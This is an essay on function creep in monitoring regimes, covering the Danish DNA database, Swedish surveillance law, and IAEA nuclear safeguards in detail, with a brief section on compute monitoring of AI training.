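# Monitoring regimes that stayed within their original purpose

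## What function creep is and how to judge whether a regime avoided it

Function creep is the gradual drift of a data-gathering system from its original purpose to uses that nobody agreed to. The term is used mainly in surveillance studies and privacy law. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz gives the example of a company that installs a system to control which workers may enter its grounds, and later uses it to track attendance or check whether people are wearing face masks.

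Monitoring regimes are the systems most exposed to function creep. They are standing arrangements of rules, staff and instruments that collect information about others in order to check something. A regime's purpose is the question its founders set it up to answer, as stated in its founding text. Its reach is what it collects and whom it covers. Some writers think all such regimes creep sooner or later. The usual counterexamples are the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and the laws that keep census answers secret. Whether these are true counterexamples depends on what counts as creep, which was unclear for a long time even though the term was in common use.

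### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops could find no earlier paper on the concept itself when he wrote *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

*Reassembling surveillance creep* (2017), by Ask Risom Bøge and Peter Lauritsen, recounts the history of the Danish police DNA database. The Danish parliament created the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault, battery and arson. Police could not register people charged with burglary. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, which had a burglary problem, spotted a loophole in the law that let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could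 draw a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt or a bottle, where the old one had needed visible blood or semen. The police collected butts and bottles from burgled premises and had the profiles stored. When they charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample, compared it with the database and left it out of the register, as the law required. Early in 2001 one suspect's sample matched four stored traces, and the police eventually brought 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts adopted the method. By 2004 the unidentified burglary traces greatly outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined.

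"Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", so the change itself can happen in full view, as it did in Denmark, where the Bornholm success became public within months. But people miss that the change amounts to a transformation. To a police district, a cigarette butt from a burglary was just another trace from a crime scene. Koops similarly writes that this sort of change looks linear but isn't.

"Transformative" means a difference in kind, so a faster search of the same profiles for the same crimes would not qualify. Koops also distinguishes creep from innovation by whether those responsible have acknowledged that the change needs discussion, and says the lack of acknowledgement is part of why creep worries people. The same new use could therefore be creep in one country and innovation in another where somebody had announced it and argued for it. In the six years of political debate before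 Denmark set up its database, nobody raised burglary.

The change is then "contestable" because people with reasons to object had no chance to raise them. A contestable change may still be right, but somebody still has to justify it. Plenty of Danes would presumably have voted to catch that burglar, and in 2005 parliament did extend the register to burglars, drug dealers and most others facing charges that carried a prison sentence. According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends that operators regularly assess how a system functions and, where it has changed, either explain why the change fits what the system is supposed to do or take steps to make it more acceptable.

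The remaining term, "proper activity", means what a system is supposed to do, as opposed to whatever it happens to be doing. Someone has to decide what that is, and if a regime has a founding text, the text is the obvious place to look. But founders can write a purpose so broad that no later use could depart from it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation, calls this "inverted function creep", in which designers aim for the widest possible use from the start and collect as much as they can under the broadest possible terms. A system designed this way does not show restraint by staying within its purpose.

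### Kornweitz's objection

Kornweitz thinks this picture is misleading because the term "creep" implies that a system has a definite function and that any departure from it is an exception. But developers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and Kornweitz counts that openness to new uses among their core features. On this view, repurposing is how such systems normally work, and calling it creep gives operators too much credit, because it implies that they normally have the system under control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on disaster-response technology, similarly holds that technologies rarely stay in their first setting. One of its examples is a flood-mapping system that could later support border surveillance.

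His best example involves no repurposing. The United Nations World Food Programme works with local partners in conflict areas to enter aid recipients' biometric data into a database called SCOPE. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might take them for people who supplied data to American agencies. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. A definition of function creep that requires a change in activity would miss this case, because the system did what it had done before and the mere possibility of another use still put people at risk.

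Kornweitz is also sceptical of the standard remedies. The purpose limitation principle in European data-protection law forbids processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. But police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override it on national security grounds. Other scholars propose building the limits into the software, so that a police system would pause and wait for a human whenever a use looked doubtful. Kornweitz replies that the belief in control by design is what enables function creep.

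The Syrian case shows that a regime can keep to its purpose and still endanger people. But it is weak evidence that every monitoring system gets repurposed, because Kornweitz draws his examples from classifiers and large personal databases, which are among the most adaptable instruments. A seal on a container door shows whether someone has opened the door, and it has few other obvious uses.

M.S. de Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?"), argues that function creep is almost impossible to prevent. He attributes it to policy-making, so his pessimism does not depend on software. In his view, policy makers are always looking for new instruments, and they use existing ones for purposes nobody intended when those instruments were developed. He thinks democratic control and formal procedures can still prevent some of the abuse.

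Bøge and Lauritsen are less fatalistic. They argue that a technology spreads only if somebody brings the law, the equipment and the other agencies into line, and that this work can fail. In 2008 the European Union adopted a plan to link its members' police DNA databases by August 2011, so that one force could query another's and get an automatic "hit" or "no hit" within 15 minutes. About five years after the deadline, the network was only partly working, because several governments had struggled to find majorities for the necessary laws and many national databases ran on home-grown software that could not communicate with the others. Such obstacles can stall function creep, but incompatible software is poor protection because it lasts only until somebody pays to replace it.

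### Four changes that look alike

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Suppose a city council passes an ordinance to put flow sensors on the water mains "to locate leaks". The method relies on readings from the small hours, because a street that keeps drawing water steadily when nearly everyone is asleep probably has a broken pipe.

After two years the city adds a sensor to the pipe of every house and takes readings every ten minutes. The monitoring now covers more, but its purpose is still to find leaks, so this is not function creep. It does make creep easier, because the new data could be used for more purposes: readings from a single house show when a family gets up and when it goes on holiday. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a similar, real case in Sweden. Swedish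 legislators had judged records of the numbers called from a landline to be much less sensitive than the calls themselves. They kept reusing that judgement, almost word for word, after such records had come to include the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone.

Suppose a drought comes, and the council publishes a proposal to use the readings to enforce a ban on watering gardens, hears objections and amends the ordinance. This is an agreed second use, meaning a new use that the parties adopt openly through the regime's own procedure. It counts as agreed even if the residents who lost the vote hate it, because they had a vote.

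An engineer at the water office looks up his former wife's house to see whether she is at home. This is a breach of the rules. Everyone involved knows it is forbidden, and if the city sacks him the purpose of the sensors has not moved an inch. (If his superiors shrug and colleagues start doing the same, that is another matter.)

Actual function creep is less dramatic. Empty houses distort the leak estimates, so the water office asks the housing department which ones are vacant. In return, the housing department asks for the list of zero-flow addresses to keep its own records accurate. A year later it is using the list to pursue owners of vacant property. The tax office cites the housing department's access to get its own, which it uses to check on people who claim a discount for living alone. Officials now use the sensors to find out who lives where. Nobody voted on this change, and nobody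 broke the ordinance, because it contains nothing about sharing data.

Real cases can be hard to classify, most often because it is unclear whether the new use was agreed. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* cites American prescription-monitoring databases as an instance of function creep. They began as a tool for prescribers, and state laws later opened them to the police. Because those laws were explicit, this looks more like an agreed second use, although one can doubt how far the patients were parties to the agreement. In Denmark, the police had been storing burglary traces for more than four years before a 2005 law legalised the practice, and the law does not change how it began. In Sweden, parliament passed every extension of preventive surveillance, but the government defended the 2007 act as no real departure from existing rules, which Naarttijärvi thinks took a very selective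 reading of the history. Parliament has hardly agreed to a change if its sponsors presented it as nothing new, so "openly" has to mean that they presented it as a change.

A regime can also get harsher while its stated purpose stays the same. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) distinguishes creep from a shift in which a system keeps the same overall role but comes to favour one way of performing it, as if the leak office stopped mending pipes and mostly fined the owners. Naarttijärvi describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the aim remains largely the same but legislators loosen the limits, usually because those limits have made the regime less effective. Neither change is creep in Koops's sense, but an account of how narrow a regime has stayed should include both.

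### Testing a claim that a regime stayed narrow

Five questions do most of the work. The Danish database shows how they run.

1. What purpose did the founders write down? The investigation of a list of serious crimes.
2. What did the regime collect? Profiles of people charged with those crimes, plus unidentified traces from any crime scene whatever.
3. Who used it? Local police districts, through the national police, and by 2004 other European forces as well.
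4. Did anyone press to use it for something else? Yes, within months, on Bornholm.
5. What happened under that pressure? The new use spread across most of the country, and parliament then wrote it into law.

The trouble is already visible in the mismatch between a narrow purpose and a very wide collection of traces. But the questions about pressure decide how much a clean record is worth, and a little probability shows why. Suppose a regime has a legal bar on other uses and has stayed narrow. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bar works should go up by the factor

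$$\frac{P(\text{stayed narrow} \mid \text{the bar works})}{P(\text{stayed narrow} \mid \text{the bar is useless})}$$

If nobody ever wanted the data for anything else, as with a city's register of park benches, the regime would have stayed narrow even with a useless bar. Both probabilities are close to 1, so the factor is close to 1 and the clean record is almost no evidence that the bar works. Now suppose that a police force pressed hard for access, that such pressure opens nine unprotected regimes in ten, and that a working bar holds eight times in ten. The factor is then 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. These numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them.

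Pressure also changes over time, so a judgment about whether a regime avoided function creep should state the date it applies to. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive surveillance, including phone-tapping under a court order, of foreigners whom it believed to belong to terrorist organisations but could not deport because they would face danger elsewhere. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending these powers to Swedish citizens and refused: "To make further exceptions is out of the question." An inquiry that reported in 1989 also refused. The limit had held under heavy pressure, but Sweden went beyond it in 2007, after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, and the government cited the old exception as precedent. Anyone who had studied the case in 1990 would reasonably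 have called it a success.

A regime that has resisted pressure of that kind disproves the claim that every monitoring system must creep, but it does not disprove de Vries's "almost impossible". A set of such cases cannot show how often creep happens, because whoever compiled it chose the cases for their outcome.

### Compute monitoring

The question has become practical for artificial intelligence because of proposals for compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips, data centres or large computations to check rules on AI development. Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Unlike ideas or code, chips and buildings are hard to hide and possible to count. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A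 rule might require developers to declare any run above a certain total, and a monitor could then check the declarations against the chips. Critics raise function creep because records good enough to expose an undeclared run would also show how much a company is computing, where, when and perhaps for which customers. Tax offices, trade ministries, intelligence services and competitors could all use that information. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about a related idea, a Chinese identity system through which an authority could trace AI agents, warning that powers granted for serious crime may spread to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. It treats this as a governance risk that no technical protocol can solve, and looks to institutions that would make creep detectable and reversible.

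## How nuclear safeguards count material for a single purpose

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, defines the purpose of the IAEA's inspections. It separates the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 from all other states. Under Article III.1, each of the others accepts safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of its obligations under the treaty, to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to bombs.

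This purpose was narrower than the Agency's original one. Under its Statute, in force since 1957, the Agency checked that the materials and equipment it supplied did not "further any military purpose", and its early agreements covered particular reactors and loads of fuel. The NPT extended safeguards to all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities but narrowed the forbidden use from any military purpose to explosives. A state without nuclear weapons may therefore run a submarine on uranium. The older agreements did not allow this use of anything they covered.

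*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) points out that the article's wording is slightly odd, because it refers to the diversion of nuclear energy in general but applies safeguards only to nuclear material. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, who have about a century of safeguards experience between them, think the drafters probably settled on what the Agency could verify at the time. Counting nuclear material would be enough, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. If they are right, the negotiators limited the purpose to what they already had the means to verify, which left inspectors less to interpret.

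### What worried Japan and West Germany

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, with Article III left blank. They had agreed on almost everything except inspection. That year Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, the largest being West Germany, opposed a provision that put safeguards only on states without nuclear weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history and treaty text.

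An industrial state would have commercial reasons to object. Foreign inspectors would enter a German or Japanese fuel plant but not the American plant that competed with it. Many inspectors are engineers, and an engineer who has spent a week in a factory can leave knowing a good deal about how it works. Stopping a production line for measurements would also cost money that the competitor did not have to spend. The United States eventually opened some of its own civil plants to the IAEA under an agreement signed in 1977, which the Bureau traces back to the NPT negotiations.

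The treaty offered some reassurance by endorsing the principle of monitoring the flow of material with instruments at "certain strategic points" and providing that safeguards should not hamper a country's economic or technological development. In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the Agency, set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member, to turn these provisions into procedures. Carlson and colleagues report that nearly 50 states took part and that the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971.

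The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. It is a model with no legal force, from which each state negotiates its own binding agreement. The document does not record which delegation asked for which paragraph, but some paragraphs are hard to explain except as responses to manufacturers' concerns. For example, a state can ask the Agency to draw a special accounting boundary around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area, and the manufacturer can keep the process inside it secret.

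### The limits in the model agreement

The IAEA's model agreement uses the words "exclusive purpose" twice, once for the state's duty to accept safeguards and once for the Agency's right to apply them. Most of the practical protection comes from the agreement's more routine paragraphs.

One limit is on what the Agency may demand from a state. It may require "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs to do its job. A state can have inspectors study particularly sensitive plant drawings on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the Agency's headquarters in Vienna. The limit does not apply to what the Agency learns from other sources, a distinction that became important later.

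Another provision requires the Agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and forbids it to pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. Staff may have the information their safeguards duties require, and the Board of Governors may have specific information about a state, in both cases only as far as the Agency needs this to fulfil its responsibilities. The second exception is broader than it looks, because the Board is made up of governments. A report on one country's plants can reach its rivals, since the Board needs such information to judge whether that country has broken its agreement.

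Access is even more restricted. During routine inspections, inspectors may see only the accounting records and the strategic points that the Agency and the state have agreed in advance. These points are chosen so that together they provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. In a fuel factory, they might be the loading dock, a weighing station and the vault.

The state can also reject an individual inspector, although repeated refusals may bring the matter before the Board, and it can send its own people with the inspectors. It normally gets at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week at others, but some visits are unannounced. If the state's information proves inadequate, the Agency can seek a special inspection at other locations after consulting the state. These limits made safeguards much better at watching declared plants than at finding undeclared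 ones, as the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme showed in 1991. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to that weakness.

The agreement also rations the inspectors' time. A site with no more than five "effective kilograms" of material gets at most one routine inspection a year. An effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by how useful it would be for a weapon: a kilogram of plutonium counts in full, and a kilogram of uranium counts for less the less enriched it is. Reactors get an allowance of one sixth of an inspector-year each, which comes to 50 days. For larger plants that handle plutonium, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

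$$30\sqrt{E}$$

where *E* is the stock or the annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, with a floor of one and a half inspector-years. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large gets only twice the inspection. Inspectors must also avoid delaying the plant, and they may not operate it or give orders to its staff. If they want a valve turned, they have to ask.

Two provisions make the limits hard to loosen quietly. Any amendment needs the consent of both the state and the Agency. If the Board adds a substance to the list of nuclear materials, the addition applies under a state's agreement only after that state accepts it. A broader use could still be added, but only as a second use that someone proposes and the state accepts.

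The drafters kept inspectors away from matters outside the purpose of safeguards, even in the rules for submarine fuel. A state that wants uranium for a permitted military use must tell the Agency how much it is withdrawing from safeguards and, as far as possible, for how long. Their arrangement may not involve the Agency approving the military activity or learning classified information about it. Safeguards apply again when the uranium returns to peaceful use.

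### How material accountancy works

The agreed objective is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the Agency needs to do much less intrusive investigation. If plutonium is missing, inspectors have to show that it is not at its recorded location, but they do not have to prove that the military ordered its removal or find where it was taken.

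The main tool of nuclear safeguards is material accountancy, which means checking a plant's records against measured amounts of nuclear material, much like stocktaking in a warehouse. In a small factory that presses plutonium powder into reactor fuel, for example, this means comparing the amount of plutonium on the books with the amount measured in the plant.

Before any plutonium arrives, the state sends the Agency a description of the factory, which the Agency uses to determine the material balance areas. A material balance area is a space, such as a store or a process hall, where everything that enters or leaves can be measured and everything inside can be inventoried. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they need more measurements.

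The operator then keeps a ledger for each area, batch by batch. Each plutonium entry lists the weight in grams and, where appropriate, the mix of isotopes (variants of the same element with different atomic weights). It also includes the date and the areas that sent and received the batch. The state reports changes in stock to the Agency within 30 days of the end of the month. After each physical stocktaking, it has 30 days to send a balance and a list of every batch found.

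Inspectors check whether the state's reports agree with the factory's records. They count the containers, weigh some of them, watch the operator take samples, and collect duplicate samples for analysis. They also check the calibration of the factory's instruments, since a scale that reads slightly low on incoming powder could hide a theft even if the operator recorded every reading correctly.

Measuring everything again on every visit would take far too long, so inspectors can close a measured container with a seal that shows tampering. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can usually rely on the old measurement. They use cameras in a similar way to monitor spaces such as a storage pool, where no one could remove fuel without moving a crane. The Agency calls these measures containment and surveillance. It may install its seals and equipment only where the state has agreed in the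 detailed arrangements for the site.

At the end of the period the Agency draws up its statement for each area. This gives the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between what the books show and what the stocktaking found, together with the limits of accuracy:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose the factory began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 120 kg and shipped 110 kg. The books should show 510 kg. The stocktaking finds 508.5 kg, so

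$$500 + 120 - 110 - 508.5 = 1.5\ \text{kg}$$

Even when nothing has been stolen, a factory's MUF is almost never exactly zero. Powder sticks to filters and pipes, scales drift, and a sample may be slightly richer than the batch it came from. MUF can even be negative, which means the factory measured more plutonium than its records show. An inspector cannot tell from the MUF alone whether a missing 1.5 kg was stolen or is stuck in the ductwork. To judge that, the Agency needs to know how large an error to expect and how large a loss would matter.

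### How much is enough for a bomb

A loss matters when it approaches a significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figures include material that would be lost in processing, so they are larger than the weight of the finished core.

| Material | Significant quantity |
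|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Now the fuel factory's 1.5 kg can be put to the test. Assume that its measurement errors follow the usual bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 kg. The Agency has to pick an alarm level, and a low one will accuse honest operators. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest balances, the alarm belongs 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

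$$1.645 \times 2 \approx 3.3\ \text{kg}$$

The factory's 1.5 kg is well below that, so there is no alarm. If somebody had removed 8 kg, MUF would vary around 8 instead of around zero, and the chance that it came out above 3.3 would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{8 - 3.3}{2}\right) \approx 0.99$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Accountancy would catch the theft about 99 times in 100. A thief content with 3 kg would escape a little more often than not, but he would need several such years to collect a significant quantity. The price is that a country with twenty material balance areas of this kind, all honest, should expect about one false alarm per round of balances.

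As plants get bigger, the method becomes less able to detect the loss of one significant quantity. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and the error in its balance is 1% of that. The standard deviation is then 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Under the same 5% rule, the alarm threshold is about 132 kg, enough for sixteen bombs by the Agency's measure. If 8 kg disappeared, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, barely more often than the 5% expected when nothing is missing.

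Better instruments can only partly solve the problem. To catch a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, the plant would need a measurement error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput, more than thirty times better than the assumed 1%. More frequent stocktaking would be more likely to catch a thief who took all 8 kg at once. But if he took two thirds of a kilogram every month, each monthly balance would look almost the same as if nothing had been stolen. The IAEA's glossary calls hiding a theft inside the measurement error "diversion into MUF" and lists it among the standard methods of concealment, along with using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

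An annual balance, however accurate, would also detect a diversion too late. The IAEA estimates that a state that had made all its other preparations could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, pure compounds in one to three weeks, and material in used fuel in one to three months. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

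So at large plants inspectors have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and interim visits. These give them reason to think that nobody has opened a container or moved material by an undeclared route since the last visit, though they don't estimate how much plutonium is in a vat. Inspectors can collect this evidence without learning much more about the process.

### The size of the operation

The safeguards system is small for what it covers. In 2025 the Agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* ("The atomic agency reveals the world's nuclear account"), an Egyptian report on the IAEA's latest annual safeguards statement. That averages about two verifications per location. The Agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals,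 according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which cites a video the Agency showed in Vienna.

An IAEA leaflet lists around 275 inspectors in 2018. In 2023, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to NEI Magazine, at more than 1,300 locations, an average of roughly eleven days per location. The time spent at each site varies widely. Under the ceiling in the model agreement, the imaginary plant with 8,000 kg of plutonium could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days a year.

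An inspectorate this small has little time to collect more than it needs, whatever its legal mandate. This restrains it somewhat, but a larger budget would remove the restraint.

### What the records are good for

An entry in a safeguards ledger records a batch's weight and isotopes, a date, and where the batch came from and went. This information would be of little use to a tax office and of no use to police investigating burglaries. It does not show who worked the shift, whether the reactor is safe or whether the electricity is cheap. It also does not show whether the government wants a bomb, since a state with perfect records may still plan to build one later.

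Other parts of the file are less innocent. The design information includes each plant's location, capacity and general layout. Shipping entries show who supplies whom, and a year of them would give a competitor a fair idea of a factory's output. An air force could use the floor plan. Cameras record whatever passes in front of them, including the people who work there. (Engineers have since built measuring devices that show inspectors only a yes or a no.)

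The gram weights have stayed within their original purpose mostly because hardly anybody outside the nuclear business has wanted them. Their absence from tax and police work is therefore poor evidence that the legal clauses hold. The layouts and shipping records are harder to protect under the secrecy paragraph, because competitors and hostile governments have always had reason to want them.

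## Where nuclear safeguards widened and where they did not

Checking a country's nuclear material against its accounts cannot reveal material it never declared. Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but its accounts gave no sign of a large secret programme to enrich uranium for bombs. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Security Council's ceasefire terms let the IAEA search far more freely than a safeguards agreement would have. Some of the hidden work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that safeguards inspectors had been visiting for years.

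Until 1991, nuclear inspectors counted declared material and did little else. People who cite nuclear inspections as a regime that stayed narrow often describe them as if this were still true.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

Inspectors check that a state's declaration is correct by confirming that the plutonium it lists is in the vault, and that it is complete by finding out whether the state has any plutonium it didn't list. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked the Agency to verify both, according to the Director General's report *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). In March 1995, the Board repeated that the system should provide credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

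The Agency holds that this gave it no new power. The model agreement gives it the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. On this view, inspectors had neglected half of their task for twenty years. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, disagreed during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In *IAEA Legal Standards*, a published debate with Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, Joyner treated the search for undeclared activities as an extra standard beyond the Agency's powers, and held that Iran met its duty if its declared material stayed in peaceful use. Ford replied that "all" nuclear material includes undeclared material.

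Ford's reading fits the wording better, since the paragraph does not contain the word "declared". Both UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) treat the power as an ordinary part of these agreements. Still, a large change in practice under an unchanged text deserves some suspicion. The Swedish government also presented its 2007 surveillance act as nothing new. The nuclear change happened much more openly. The Board debated it over four years, after a scandal that every member government knew about, and nobody could have expected inspectors to carry on as before. But the consent was collective. The Board's 35 governments decided how to read agreements that many other states had signed, and did not amend them.

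Inspectors were still looking for nuclear material on its way to a bomb, so the purpose stayed the same. But the search no longer had a natural end, because inspectors cannot close a search for something that may not exist the way an accountant closes a material balance each year. Bytchkov and Carlson write in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that the Agency can say with certainty only that it has not detected signs of diversion or undeclared work. They ask how intensive and frequent the checks must be to support a conclusion that there is none. The answer determines how much the Agency needs to know about a country, and that amount has no obvious upper limit.

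### The Additional Protocol

The Agency started with measures it thought existing agreements already allowed, such as using satellite images. It wanted new legal authority for other measures, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that countries can add to their safeguards agreements.

A state that adopts the Protocol has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including every stage from uranium mining to waste storage, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. For example, a firm that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, may never have held any uranium, so the older system of accounts and strategic points did not cover it. Under the Protocol, the state has to report what the firm makes, and inspectors can ask to visit.

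During these visits, which the Agency calls complementary access, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site. The Agency must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if inspectors are already there for an inspection. Under the Protocol, it may not use the visits for mechanical, systematic checking of everything the state reports.

Inspectors may collect environmental samples well beyond declared sites when the IAEA considers it necessary. They wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment changes the mix of isotopes, so a few particles can suggest that somebody has handled enriched uranium in a building where the state reports none. Because the method is so sensitive, its results can also be misleading. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization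 and Development of Safeguards* (2014), staff check an inconsistent result for ordinary causes such as a mislabelled sample or contamination from elsewhere.

Under the Protocol's managed access rules, a state can ask to limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build a bomb. For example, the state might cover a machine or switch off a screen. But these limits must not prevent inspectors from establishing that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

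Each state decides separately whether to accept these measures. By May 2023, 135 of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified a protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). Iran applied one provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021. The Agency's annual conclusion covers only declared material in a state without a protocol, but once a state has one, the Agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful use. It first drew that conclusion for two states in its report for 1999.

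Governments agreed in principle that more transparent states should receive fewer routine inspections, as Mark Hibbs notes in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (2014). A country can therefore reveal far more about its industry and have fewer inspections at its reactors. Iran has been less free than most states to decide whether to join the Protocol, because Western governments hold that international resolutions oblige it to ratify and apply it.

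### How the Agency decides where to look

A less well-known reform, the State-level concept, caused more trouble. The Agency's old Safeguards Criteria set how often inspectors should visit a plant and what they should do there, based on the type of plant and the material in it. Two countries with identical reactors got the same treatment, regardless of their alliances. Under the State-level concept, a term the Agency introduced in its annual report for 2004, staff plan the inspections for each country as a whole.

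IAEA staff start by working out every technically plausible way in which the country could obtain material for a bomb. In an example from the IAEA's 2013 report, a country whose only nuclear plant is a reactor could divert used fuel and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant. Staff would then set an objective of detecting such extraction, and might take swipe samples at the country's research institutes and study what is known of its research. They do the same for the other paths, rank them all and write an annual plan. Six "State-specific factors" influence the result, including the country's technical capabilities and how well it cooperates with the Agency.

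The Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, developed most of this itself. Bytchkov and Carlson call it "the most controversial part" of the changes since 1991, and report that governments received only limited official information until 2012, when several began to ask how the Agency was applying the concept. That year the General Conference of all member states requested a report. Function creep often starts when an exceptional measure gradually becomes normal, and according to Hibbs, the Agency also had to clarify whether its deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it meant to use routinely elsewhere.

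Russia objected most strongly. In his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2014) at a Vienna symposium, Ambassador Grigory Berdennikov defended the old criteria as naturally resistant to politics, because the quantity of material and the type of plant determined the inspectors' workload. He feared that more discretion could turn safeguards into a way to pressure some countries and reward others for loyalty. Two of the six factors, the state's cooperation and the Agency's past experience there, seemed to him to depend on the Secretariat's opinion.

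Berdennikov was particularly worried about intelligence supplied as third-party information, the Agency's term for anything a state, organisation or private person volunteers about another state. He warned that intelligence services might use inspectors to check their own suspicions, and so turn the Department of Safeguards "into their branch". He wanted the Agency to accept such information only if it arrived officially and openly, and to defend its credibility before the Board.

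An intelligence service could learn from nuclear inspections without a corrupt inspector and without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose the service suspects that a warehouse contains centrifuges and gives the address to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors ask to visit, and the Agency tells its Board of Governors that they found nothing or that the state turned them away. In either case, the service learns something it could not find out alone.

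The Agency replied that third-party information was a very small part of what it used. In 2014 it was receiving around 700,000 accounting entries a year from states, against about 150 reports of denied requests to buy nuclear-related goods. But volume is a poor measure of influence. According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, third-party information formed the basis of almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance. That is plausible, since states rarely report their own cheating.

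Hibbs adds two facts that are awkward for Moscow. Russia disclosed information about South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it gave the Agency information supporting its doubts that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Outside intelligence can therefore help clear a country as well as implicate it. Berdennikov's rule would make accusations easier to contest, but few intelligence services would share a tip if they had to reveal its source.

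The Secretariat made substantial concessions in its reports of 2013 and 2014. It promised that the concept would not create new rights or obligations or change how existing ones were interpreted. Accountancy would remain the core of the system. The concept would not indirectly impose the Additional Protocol's requirements on states that had no such protocol, and political considerations would not affect planning. Staff would examine third-party information critically and raise any concern first with the state in question. In September 2014 the General Conference added, by consensus, that a state must agree to the practical arrangements for field measures not already in place.

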